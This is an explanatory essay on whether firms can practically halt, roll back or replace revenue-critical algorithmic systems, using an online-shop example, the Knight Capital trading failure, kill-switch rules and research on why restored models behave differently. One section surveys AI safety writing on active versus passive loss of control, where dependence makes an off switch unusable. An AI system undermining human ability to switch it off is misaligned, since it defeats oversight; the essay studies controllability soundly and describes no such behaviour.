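# Whether firms can practically switch off or roll back revenue-critical algorithmic systems

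## What it means to be able to switch an algorithmic system off

Many firms make their money through software that makes decisions without a person approving each one. A social network uses it to choose which posts a user sees, an airline to set fares, and a trading firm to buy and sell shares faster than any human could. Much of this software now relies on machine learning, in which a program works out the rules for its decisions from records of past behaviour. A firm nearly always has the right to stop a system it runs, but it is less clear whether it could do so in practice. People disagree about this partly because "switching off" covers several operations, and a firm has to prepare for each of them separately.

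### The parts of a production system

Suppose an online shop sells 40,000 household products. When a customer searches for "kettle", an algorithm sets the order of the results, which greatly affects which kettles sell.

The core of the system is a trained model, a file of numbers that estimates how likely a customer is to buy a product, given a description of both. Every night the shop runs a training program on its sales records to make a new model, which differs slightly from the previous one. The descriptions consist of features, which are single inputs such as a product's price, its delivery time or the clicks it got last week. Other programs calculate the features from the shop's data. Serving software receives the customer's search, gathers the features, runs the model on every kettle, sorts the results and sends back the page in a fraction of a second.

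The ranking also has downstream consumers, meaning other systems that take a model's output as their input. The shop's advertising system bids more to advertise products that rank high, and its stock system orders more of them from suppliers. The shop also has a fallback, a simpler system or procedure that it keeps ready in case the ranking has to be switched off. Here, the fallback is a list of products sorted by last month's sales.

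The model is a small part of an algorithmic system. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues estimated from their experience at Google that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. Later studies reviewed in *The Deployment Wall* (2026) similarly found that data, integration and operations take up most of the work. Sculley and colleagues also warned of "undeclared consumers". If a model's predictions sit in a log that anyone in the firm can read, another team may start using them without telling anyone. At the shop, the people who write the weekly newsletter might have been picking products from the ranking's log for a year without the ranking team knowing.

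Real systems are much bigger than the shop's. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes how Instagram came to run more than 1,000 models, which rank posts, comments, notifications and suggestions of whom to tag. Within one part of the app, the models run in stages, and those in later stages need more computation and rank fewer candidates. To switch off "the algorithm", a firm would therefore have to deal with a large collection of models, and somebody would have to know what each one does. Meta's engineers concede that for a time they could not keep up with the growth, and that teams kept separate lists of their models, if they kept lists at all.

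### Halt, rollback, reversion and deletion

A halt stops a system's output at once and puts nothing in its place. If an online shop halts its search ranking, a customer looking for a kettle gets an empty page or an error message. A kill switch is a control that engineers build in advance to halt a system, either by hand or automatically when a measure passes a set limit. The shop's switch could trip when more than a tenth of searches return out-of-stock products at the top.

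A rollback puts an earlier version of the same system back into service. The shop would load Monday's model in place of Tuesday's, the obvious remedy if the overnight training went wrong. *The ML Test Score*, a checklist of 28 tests that Breck, Cai and colleagues drew up at Google, counts quick and safe rollback as one sign that a system is ready for production. It advises operators to practise rollbacks when there is no emergency. But the shop would still rank products by predicted behaviour after a rollback, so a rollback does not help if that way of ranking is itself the problem.

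A reversion replaces the system with a simpler one. The shop could show its list of bestsellers, apply a fixed rule such as cheapest first, or have an employee arrange the page. The customer would still see kettles, but probably in a less useful order.

Deletion erases the model. The shop could undo a halt, a rollback or a reversion the same afternoon, because the files are still there, but after a deletion it would have to train a new model. Regulators sometimes order deletion when a firm has built its models from unlawfully obtained data, and lawyers call such an order algorithmic disgorgement. The shop retrains its model every night, so if it deletes Tuesday's model but keeps training on the same records, it will have a very similar one by Wednesday morning.

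NIST, the US standards institute, uses slightly different categories in its playbook on AI risk. It asks organisations to be ready to "supersede" (bypass), disengage or deactivate a system, temporarily or permanently. This applies to single components as well as whole systems. NIST also asks organisations to have backup systems and to study the upstream and downstream effects beforehand.

A firm may be capable of one of these operations but not another. Suppose the shop's engineers can cut off the ranking in a second, but the bestseller list reads from a database that the shop closed two years ago. The shop can then halt the ranking but cannot revert to the list. If the list works, but each night's model overwrites the last and nobody keeps copies, the shop can revert to the list but cannot roll back to an earlier model.

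Rollback can also fail because of the software around the model. Breck and colleagues describe a model that needs an operation found only in the newest serving software, so an older server cannot load it. If the shop restored its old serving software but kept Tuesday's model, it could have no ranking at all. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a failure with an even smaller cause. Servers in a group regularly signal to each other that they are running, and a server on the old version drops any connection that has been silent for more than five seconds. A new release lengthens the interval between signals to ten seconds. While both versions are running, which happens when engineers install the release and again when they withdraw it, the old servers drop their connections to the new ones. AWS therefore checks that every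 release is safe both to install and to roll back.

Even if the shop erases the ranking model completely, the advertising system can keep bidding from last night's scores, and kettles that the stock system ordered last week are already on a lorry. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how AI could contribute to catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it takes part in. They note that stopping the source may prevent further damage but still leave earlier consequences in place.

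A firm may be able to switch off one of its models but not another. When an experimental model on Instagram malfunctions, an engineer can end the experiment and send its small share of traffic back to the main model. But when the main model malfunctions, Meta writes that it is not possible to "just turn it off".

### Formal and practical power

Formal power is the legal right and the technical means to switch a system off. Practical power is formal power that its holder could use in time and at a cost it could afford. To tell them apart, a firm has to ask four questions about each operation.

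Being able to switch a system off requires a working control, and a switch that nobody has tried since the last redesign may not count as one. In a poll by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT audit, security and related fields, 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Only 12% reported a documented process that their organisation tests regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI security gap*. These figures measure what respondents know, and an auditor may be unaware of a switch that the organisation's engineers use every month.

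Whether a firm can switch a system off in time depends on how fast the harm grows. A bad order of kettles costs the shop a little each hour, while a pricing error that sells them at a tenth of their cost could empty the warehouse within hours. ISACA reported that 56% of the people in the same poll did not know how long a halt would take after a security incident, while 32% thought an hour or less and 7% thought longer. Replacing a system usually takes more time than halting it. Engineers at Meta used to move traffic to a new model about 20% at a time because they lacked the spare machines to run both versions in full, and backing out of a launch took hours at each stage. Someone also has to notice a fault before they can respond to it, which adds to the delay. Automatic limits shorten this part because they can act before anyone understands what is wrong.

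Being able to switch a system off depends partly on whether someone is entitled to do it. A company is entitled to stop its own ranking system whenever it likes, but the engineer on duty at three in the morning may have the password without permission to use it, or may not know whether the model matters. Before Meta built a central register of its models, the engineer on call had to track down a model's owner to find out how important it was.

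*Can the firm bear the result?* For the shop, the result is mostly lost sales, with some supplier trouble and annoyed customers. Where a system supports an essential service, stopping it may harm people outside the firm and may be more dangerous than letting it run.

A firm has formal power to switch off or roll back a system if it has both the control and the entitlement to do so. That power is practical only if the firm can also act in time and afford the cost. On the Friday before Christmas, the shop might have practical power to roll its system back but not to halt it, because halting it would cost too much.

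Research on human oversight of AI makes similar distinctions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the people in charge are able to act, which includes their authority, skill and willingness, from whether intervention is feasible in the situation, given the effort, delay, and economic and reputational cost. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to affect the system, enough knowledge of it, self-control, and fitting intentions. By this standard, a manager who could stop a harmful system but will not make the effort is failing at oversight.

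The four questions above leave out willingness because including it would make it impossible to distinguish firms that cannot switch a system off from firms that won't bear the cost of doing so. A shop that could survive without its ranking system but prefers not to try is still able to switch it off.

### The argument from dependence

None of this assumes that the system resists being switched off. The shop's ranking does not detect or resist attempts to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop supervising them because the decisions are too fast or opaque to follow or because people trust them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive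 pressure as a further cause of the passive kind. A firm that cannot do without its ranking is much nearer to the passive kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If the shop cannot stop its ranking, the reason is how the shop has arranged its business.

The idea that dependence alone could make an off switch unusable is not new. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier writer's prediction that people would come to rely on machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares this dependence to our reliance on power grids, which no country can shut down without immense harm. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the idea to a single organisation rather than a whole society. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access but still find it increasingly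 hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallbacks, staff who have kept their expertise, and rehearsed changeover procedures can all make intervention easier.

For a firm with a revenue-critical system, the argument runs as follows:

1. A power is practical only if its holder can bear the result of using it.
2. The firm's revenue depends on the system.
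3. Other systems depend on it.
4. Users expect it.

Therefore the firm's formal power to switch the system off is practically unusable.

The argument assumes, without stating it, that switching off would cost more than the firm can bear. Premises 2 to 4 establish only that it would cost something, so the size of each dependence matters as much as its existence. The type of operation also matters, because a shop that would not survive a month-long halt might hardly notice a reversion.

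Premise 1 depends partly on what "practical" means, which no measurement will settle. Past cases are still relevant, because if firms have stopped important systems at heavy cost and stayed in business, anyone who relies on the premise has to say at what point the consequences go from painful to unbearable.

The revenue premise is easier to test. Suppose the shop takes £1 million a week through its ranked pages. Much of that would still come in without the ranking, since most people who want a kettle will buy one from a plainer list. The incremental revenue is the amount the shop would lose if it replaced the ranking with a stated alternative. To measure it, the shop can keep a randomly chosen holdout group of customers on the bestseller list. If sales to that group run at a rate equivalent to £940,000 a week across all customers, the incremental revenue is £60,000, or 6%. Breck and colleagues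 similarly recommend regular comparison with a very simple model to see what the sophisticated one is worth. A short experiment will miss customers who drift away over a year. It also leaves the advertising and stock systems running on the ranking's output, so it cannot measure the effect of losing that output.

The shop can assess how much other systems depend on the ranking by listing everything that uses its output and checking records of what broke in past outages. The list will omit undeclared consumers. The shop would probably learn more from a planned shutdown on a quiet morning than from its diagrams, because the newsletter would come out blank. Some systems affect each other even though neither uses the other's output. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page on which one system chooses the products and another chooses the reviews. A change in the products changes what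 people click, and those clicks affect which reviews the second system chooses.

Evidence about users' expectations should come from whether people leave, complain but stay, or fail to notice when a firm withdraws or changes a system. Surveys are weaker evidence, since many of the shop's customers don't know that a model decides the order of products on the page, and they may only expect to find a decent kettle quickly. Customers who leave also stop spending, so a revenue experiment that runs for long enough already includes part of this loss, and adding the two together would count that part twice.

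## Kill switches and manual halts in automated trading

Stock trading has unusually detailed rules on how firms must be able to halt their algorithms. A trading firm's software can send thousands of orders a minute, and each completed trade commits money. On 1 August 2012, a software fault nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Knight was free to stop its software at any moment, but took about 45 minutes to do so.

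### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault lay in SMARS, a program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS took a "parent" order, split it where necessary into smaller "child" orders, and sent those out until the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using one SMARS function, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg was designed to stop sending child orders when a count of the shares traded reached the size of the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after the parent order was complete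 if anyone had activated it.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could use a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to open on 1 August. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determined which function SMARS ran. From 27 July technicians copied the new code onto the eight SMARS servers, a few at a time, but one technician missed the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. An order with the flag set to "yes" would now run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

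At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to start sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30, it had sent 97 of these emails to a group of Knight's staff. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth repeatedly sent child orders for each parent order, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's software had recorded the parent orders as complete, but that information did not reach SMARS.

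At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account where Knight temporarily put trades it could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the position was coming from.

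Knight's technology team looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made matters worse. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". On those servers the flag had activated the new programme, but without the new code it activated Power Peg, so all seven began to repeat what the eighth had been doing. The SEC's order says Power Peg was "present on those servers" but doesn't explain how, given that the new code was supposed to replace it. Most likely, uninstalling the update restored the previous version of SMARS, including Power Peg. The team had rolled back the software but not the flag on the incoming orders. AWS's rule that every release should be safe to withdraw as well as to install is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch.

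Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. (The SEC's order lists 4 million executions and "millions" of orders, while an SEC press release (2013) gives more than 4 million orders.) Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

The cost of halting does not explain the delay. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reports that Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was $289 million, which is roughly $4.6 million per trading day. The fault in SMARS was costing about $10 million a minute, so closing the firm for the day would have given up about as much revenue as the fault cost in half a minute. This comparison leaves out any customers who might have left for good after a halt, but they had more reason to leave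 after what actually happened. Knight's shares fell 32% that day and another 63% the next.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS, its order router, when SMARS itself malfunctioned, and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight knew how to build a kill switch, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profit and loss passed a limit, but it had not put one on the router. Its compliance reviews had never covered the possibility of a router malfunction. Ten months earlier, a different desk had lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

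The jrvarma.in post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* disputes the SEC's reasoning. It calls the missing test in 2005 the biggest failure and the uncopied file perhaps the least serious. It also argues that it is unreasonable to expect checks inside SMARS when other programs had already checked the orders, just as a program does not ask for a customer's password again at every step. But the orders that reached SMARS were fine. SMARS itself created the excess orders, so only a check on its output could have caught them.

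### Controls on a single order, a firm and a market

A trading firm can stop a bad order before it reaches the market by using software that checks the order's price, value and size, and the number of messages the firm is sending, against preset limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to set these pre-trade limits. It sets detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, and the UK has kept its own version. Supervisors distinguish "hard" blocks, which a trader cannot override, from "soft" blocks, which warn the trader and can be dismissed.

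Limits on single orders do little against a fault like Knight's, where the damage came from the number of orders. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU markets supervisor ESMA, therefore asks firms to add up the child orders and compare the total with the parent order, so that a looping algorithm cannot exceed it. RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat. This limit works as an automatic kill switch, because the system disables itself when the strategy reaches it and stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

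RTS 6 requires a firm to have its own emergency switch, called "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The supervisor, ESMA, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one button wired to every system, provided that a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them.

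This definition covers only cancelling unexecuted orders, which does not reverse completed trades or stop a running algorithm from sending new orders. Knight would also have had to disconnect SMARS. RTS 6 separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the orders and positions left over.

Brokers and exchanges can also block a trading firm's orders. Under RTS 6, brokers that let clients send orders to an exchange through the broker's connection must be able to stop those orders. Exchanges introduced a similar control for their members after Knight. *Exchanges Bank on 'Kill Switches' to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares* (Flanagan, 2012) reports that the four main US exchange groups announced kill switches in September 2012, and that two of them, Direct Edge and Bats, had both manual and automatic versions running within a few months. Critics expected exchanges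 to set the limits too high to matter, or to react too slowly. They also doubted that an exchange could tell a runaway algorithm from one that had a lot of orders to send. The firm is better placed to judge, because it knows what its customers asked for.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. In the US, all stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Separate rules pause trading in single stocks that move too sharply. These halts respond to price moves, whatever the cause, so they also stop firms that have done nothing wrong. They may also miss a fault at one firm. Knight Capital bought some stocks and sold others, so its effects on an index would have partly cancelled out.

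### What the rules require, and whether firms comply

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers that access. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous or duplicate orders, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. It must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when the fault occurred. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March of that year, but because of a drafting error it confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying.

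Rule 15c3-5 is mostly about preventing bad orders and does not prescribe a kill switch. The SEC nevertheless treated Knight's lack of guidance on when to disconnect as a violation. The case was the agency's first under the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty, much less than its trading loss.

RTS 6 also requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who does. Firms need a written policy on when to use the kill functionality and must test their emergency arrangements every year. They must also check that their controls still work at twice the heaviest traffic of the past six months. Knight's monitor lagged and might well have failed that test.

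Supervisors have recently published three assessments of how well firms follow such rules. The most favourable is the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), in which the UK's financial regulator examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Most of the weaknesses concerned who was responsible for what. Some firms had not recorded who owned a control or who was approved to operate an algorithm, and some compliance staff understood the controls poorly. The FCA later disclosed in its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had required formal assurances of improvement from two firms.

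ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. ESMA found that most firms had built these controls into their trading, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust". Its non-binding guidance also covers rented algorithms, which a firm should be able to suspend without the supplier's consent or help.

FINRA, which supervises brokers in the US, lists failings under Rule 15c3-5 in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, or exempted certain types of order, including aggressively priced ones. Some lacked adequate procedures for changing limits during the day, including for reversing temporary increases. Others relied on a supplier's controls without understanding them, or let an exchange set their limits. FINRA does not say how many firms had each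 failing, so the list does not show how common these mistakes are.

These findings mainly concern limits and paperwork. The FCA's published review does not discuss kill switches, and neither ESMA's briefing nor FINRA's findings on market access include measurements of how long firms take to halt trading. Most firms probably now have the kind of limits that Knight's router lacked, but it is much less certain that their staff would use a manual switch within a minute.

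### What a halt costs

A halt stops new trades, but the firm still holds the positions it has already built up. When Knight stopped SMARS, it owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks (a long position) and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in another 74 (a short position). It would lose money if the first group fell or the second rose. Popper reported that the losses appeared to have come afterwards, when Knight sold overvalued shares back to the market for less than it had paid. Knight's own orders had helped to move the prices. In 37 of the stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. An earlier halt would have left a smaller position to unwind, but any halt after the first few seconds of trading would have cost Knight money.

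A halt can also interrupt a hedge, a second trade that offsets the risk of the first. A market maker, for example, continuously offers to buy and sell a share and earns the small gap between the two prices. If it bought 200,000 shares at $50 each, its software would normally hedge them by immediately selling $10 million of index futures, contracts on which the seller gains when the market falls. But if a fault elsewhere in the software was losing $4,000 a minute, and the kill switch stopped everything after the purchase and before the hedge, the firm would be left holding $10 million of unhedged shares.

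Suppose the repair takes 30 minutes and the share moves in line with the market. If the market falls 2% in that time, the firm loses $200,000, which the hedge would have recovered, and if it rises 2%, the firm gains the same amount. The halt saves the firm the $120,000 that the fault would have cost, but exposes it to market moves that could easily cost more.

The firm could avoid the gamble by selling the shares by hand. If selling so many at once lowers the price by 0.5%, the firm loses $50,000. Halting and selling would then cost less than letting the fault run only if the repair took more than 12.5 minutes. With a ten-minute repair, the firm would lose less money by leaving the faulty software on.

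With a more selective switch, the firm could stop the faulty algorithm, leave the hedging algorithm running and avoid most of the risk. That is a practical reason for the European requirement to know which algorithm sent each order, and for ESMA's insistence that a firm can withdraw any subset of its orders.

Other traders may also get worse prices when a market maker withdraws, because the market becomes less liquid, meaning there are fewer offers to buy and sell. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity, and if several of them halted during a sharp fall, prices could fall further and trigger the limits of firms that were still trading. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and ESMA recommends gradual procedures alongside the emergency button. A broker's customers may also struggle to replace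 it. A consultant told Popper that large retail brokers would probably find alternatives to Knight, but that smaller firms might have trouble doing so immediately.

### Whether trading is a special case

Someone who doubts that firms can switch off their revenue-critical systems might dismiss the evidence from trading because it doesn't show whether a firm would stop a system that was still making money. A trading fault costs the firm its own money within seconds, so stopping is the profitable choice. A social network's feed might harm people slowly while bringing in as much revenue as ever.

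Knight did have an overwhelming financial reason to stop, but it kept trading for 45 minutes because its staff were trying to diagnose the fault and had no rule for when to give up and disconnect. A firm with a weaker reason to stop would need at least as much preparation, however fast its losses arrived.

Stopping is not always the profitable choice in trading either, as the market maker with the ten-minute repair shows. An algorithm can also make money for its owner while disrupting the market for everyone else. RTS 6 still requires firms to watch for disorderly trading and be ready to withdraw, whether or not they are losing money. Tight limits create a similar conflict because they sometimes block good trades. FINRA does not explain why some firms set limits at unreasonable levels or exempt aggressive orders, but reluctance to lose trades is one plausible reason.

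I think the objection is much more persuasive about what triggers a halt.

A trading firm can automate its kill switch because some numbers change quickly when something goes wrong, such as the size of its position or the ratio of child orders to parent orders. An online shop could do the same for a pricing algorithm by blocking any price below cost. A social network has no comparable number for a feed that makes some of its users miserable, and its revenue may not fall. Somebody would have to decide to stop the feed on disputed evidence, knowing roughly how much revenue the company would lose. Stock exchanges also close every afternoon, so a trading firm has hours to repair its software without losing business, while a feed has users at all hours.

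## Why restoring an old model may not restore the old behaviour

A service that runs around the clock has good reason to prefer a rollback to a halt, because people can keep using it while engineers look for the fault. With ordinary software, a rollback usually restores the old behaviour too. If a new version of a tax calculator adds sales tax twice, restoring the previous version fixes the error, however long the new one ran. Knight's failed repair was an exception, because incoming orders still carried a flag that the old code handled differently. Rolling back a machine-learning model often fails to restore the old behaviour.

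Suppose the online shop replaced its ranking model in March and wants the old one back in June. Given the same inputs, the old file will produce the same scores as it did in March. But the order of the kettles and how customers respond to it also depend on things that loading the old file doesn't change: the inputs the model now gets, the data the shop has stored since March, and the customers and sellers, who have had three months to get used to the new ranking.

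The shop also needs to have kept the file for March's model, because it cannot count on recreating that model from March's records. Breck and colleagues point out that training twice on the same data often gives two different models, partly because training starts from random numbers. The two may be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual products.

### Changed inputs and stored data

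The old model works properly only if each feature still means what it meant during training. Suppose that in April the shop started recording delivery times in working days instead of calendar days, and retrained its model to match. A kettle that takes a week to arrive now has a delivery time of 5 instead of 7. March's model would rank it as though it arrived two days sooner, and slow products would move up the page. No alarm would go off, because 5 is a normal delivery time. Breck and colleagues warn that an upgrade to a data source can change a feature's meaning in this way without producing any strange values.

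If the shop has deleted the program that calculated an old feature, its engineers will have to rewrite it, and the new version may give slightly different numbers. Engineers call a difference between the features used in training and those used in operation "training/serving skew". Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that skew had caused problems for many of them, but few tested for it.

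Firms that build products on language models have a similar problem with prompts, the written instructions they send to the model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) explains that developers need to adapt their prompts when a model's behaviour changes. A firm that adapted its prompts to the new version should restore the old prompts along with the old model.

Data collected under the newer model can also affect the older one after it is restored. If the June ranking put a £15 kettle at the top of the page, thousands of people may have clicked on it mainly because it was there. Clicks from the previous week are one of the ranking's features, so March's model would rank the kettle highly too. The shop also retrains every night, and unless someone intervenes, the next model will learn from three months of clicks on the withdrawn ranking. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases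 Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes this feedback loop and finds that users' behaviour becomes more alike with each cycle. The shop could leave those months out of the training data, but it would then lose what it had learned about products launched since March.

With a chatbot or a coding assistant, the stored data include conversations and tasks that are still in progress. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one language model conduct a conversation up to the last reply and another write that reply. They then compared the results with conversations the second model had handled throughout. Switching changed the success rate on an instruction-following test by −8 to +13 percentage points, depending on the pair of models. A rollback swaps two versions of one model, so the closest comparison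 is between models of the same family. Switches within OpenAI's GPT-5 family made almost no difference to question answering, but the smallest GPT-5 model did about ten points better on the instruction test when it took over from a larger one than when it handled the whole conversation.

Longer tasks leave more unfinished work and history for the restored model to inherit. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model take over programming problems that a weaker one had started. When the stronger model received the full history, it recovered only 47% of the difference in quality between the two Claude models they tested, and 36% for the two GPT models. When it received the edited code without the history, it recovered 64% and 84% respectively. The Claude pair did better still when the stronger model started again from scratch, which cost slightly more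 than passing on the code alone but much less than passing on the full history. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, deleting the history made the results worse. These pairs differ in ability more than two successive versions usually would, but a firm that rolls back a coding assistant must also decide whether to pass on the history of unfinished tasks. If it is withdrawing the new version because of poor work, it may do better to discard that history.

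The world outside the shop also changes. By June there are kettles on sale that did not exist in March, and customers may be more worried about electricity bills. This causes dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. Breck and colleagues recommend measuring its effect by testing models of different ages on a small share of users. A shop that has done this knows roughly how old a model can be before its rankings are too poor to use.

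### When people respond to the model

The model itself causes some of the change in the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects a default, the higher rate makes a default more likely.

In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers in its file. D(θ) is the distribution of the data when the firm acts on that model, meaning how often each combination of features and outcomes occurs. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a single case Z. The model's average loss on the data it gives rise to is its performative risk:

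PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

A firm that adjusts θ to reduce the error also changes the cases that the model will meet. Most firms deal with this by retraining on whatever data the current model has produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is at a *stable point* if retraining it on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged, because no other model would have a lower loss on that data.

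Suppose 8% of a bank's borrowers would default if it charged them nothing extra for risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by 0.2 points through higher interest. The bank predicts 8% and sees 9.6% of borrowers default. It retrains, predicts 9.6% and sees 9.92%. The predictions approach 10%, where they match the actual default rate, since 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss function is suitably bowl-shaped and the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. The model that retraining settles on is not necessarily the best one, because a different model might produce data that are easier to predict.

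In this theory, restoring an old model restores the old behaviour, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever a firm uses it. If the bank went back to predicting 8%, defaults would return to 9.6% immediately, whatever it had predicted in the meantime.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption. In their version, the data in each round depend on the current model and on the data from the round before:

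dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

Here d is the distribution of the data, and Tr, the "transition map", is the rule by which the population responds. In one of their examples, a fraction δ of the data adjusts to the current model in each round and the rest stays as it was:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ).

If δ is 0.1 a week, about 65% of the data reflect a new model after ten weeks of use (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the firm then restores the old model, about 23% of the data still reflect the new one ten weeks later.

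The equivalent of a stable point is now a *stable pair* of a model and a distribution. The distribution stays the same as long as the firm keeps using the model, and no other model has a lower loss on that distribution. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that users have stopped adapting at this point.

Brown and colleagues also show when a rollback will eventually succeed. They use ε for how strongly the next round's data react to a change in the current data or the model. If ε is below 1, any two populations facing the same model become more alike each round, so the data under a restored model eventually settle in the same state wherever they started. The history affects only how long this takes. If ε is 1 or more, this is no longer guaranteed, and the data might swing between two states or settle in a new one. A firm can't easily find out which case it is in. Brown and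 colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to check whether a real population follows a fixed rule, let alone how sensitive it is. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that outside events can also change where the data settle while the firm is waiting.

### Slow recovery and incomplete recovery

Habits can form much faster than they fade. Suppose the shop's new model favours discounted products, and each week another 2% of customers start to put off buying until they see a discount. After ten weeks, 20% of customers have this habit. If the shop then goes back to the old model and 0.2% of all customers lose the habit each week, it will take 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 weeks to disappear.

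If the shop had rolled back after one week, it would have needed only ten weeks to recover. The delay also depends on how the habit fades. If a tenth of the customers who still had the habit lost it each week, the share with the habit would fall from 20% to 2% in about 22 weeks. In the slower case, the search page would look as it did in March, but for months nearly a fifth of customers would still be waiting for discounts. A manager who saw the weak sales might conclude that the old model had never worked well.

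The shop eventually gets its old customers back, but *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* (Zeng, Yeung and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which some rollbacks never fully worked. The simulation began with real records of which films people had watched and liked. At each step, every user dropped their oldest film and chose a new one from a list of recommendations. The researchers could set the algorithm to favour popular films or obscure ones. They measured inequality between films with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all films are equally popular and close to 1 if a single film has the whole audience. In one set of records, it started at 0.67, rose to 0.88 when the algorithm favoured popular films, and fell to 0.31 when it favoured obscure ones.

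In a simulation, Zeng and colleagues switched a recommendation algorithm from favouring obscure films to favouring popular ones, and the audience became as concentrated as if the algorithm had favoured popular films all along. Switching the other way undid only part of the concentration. The algorithm recommended films by comparing their audiences, so it could not recommend a film again once that film had lost its whole audience. Physicists call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis. A real film service could avoid some of it by keeping its old viewing records, which the simulation discarded.

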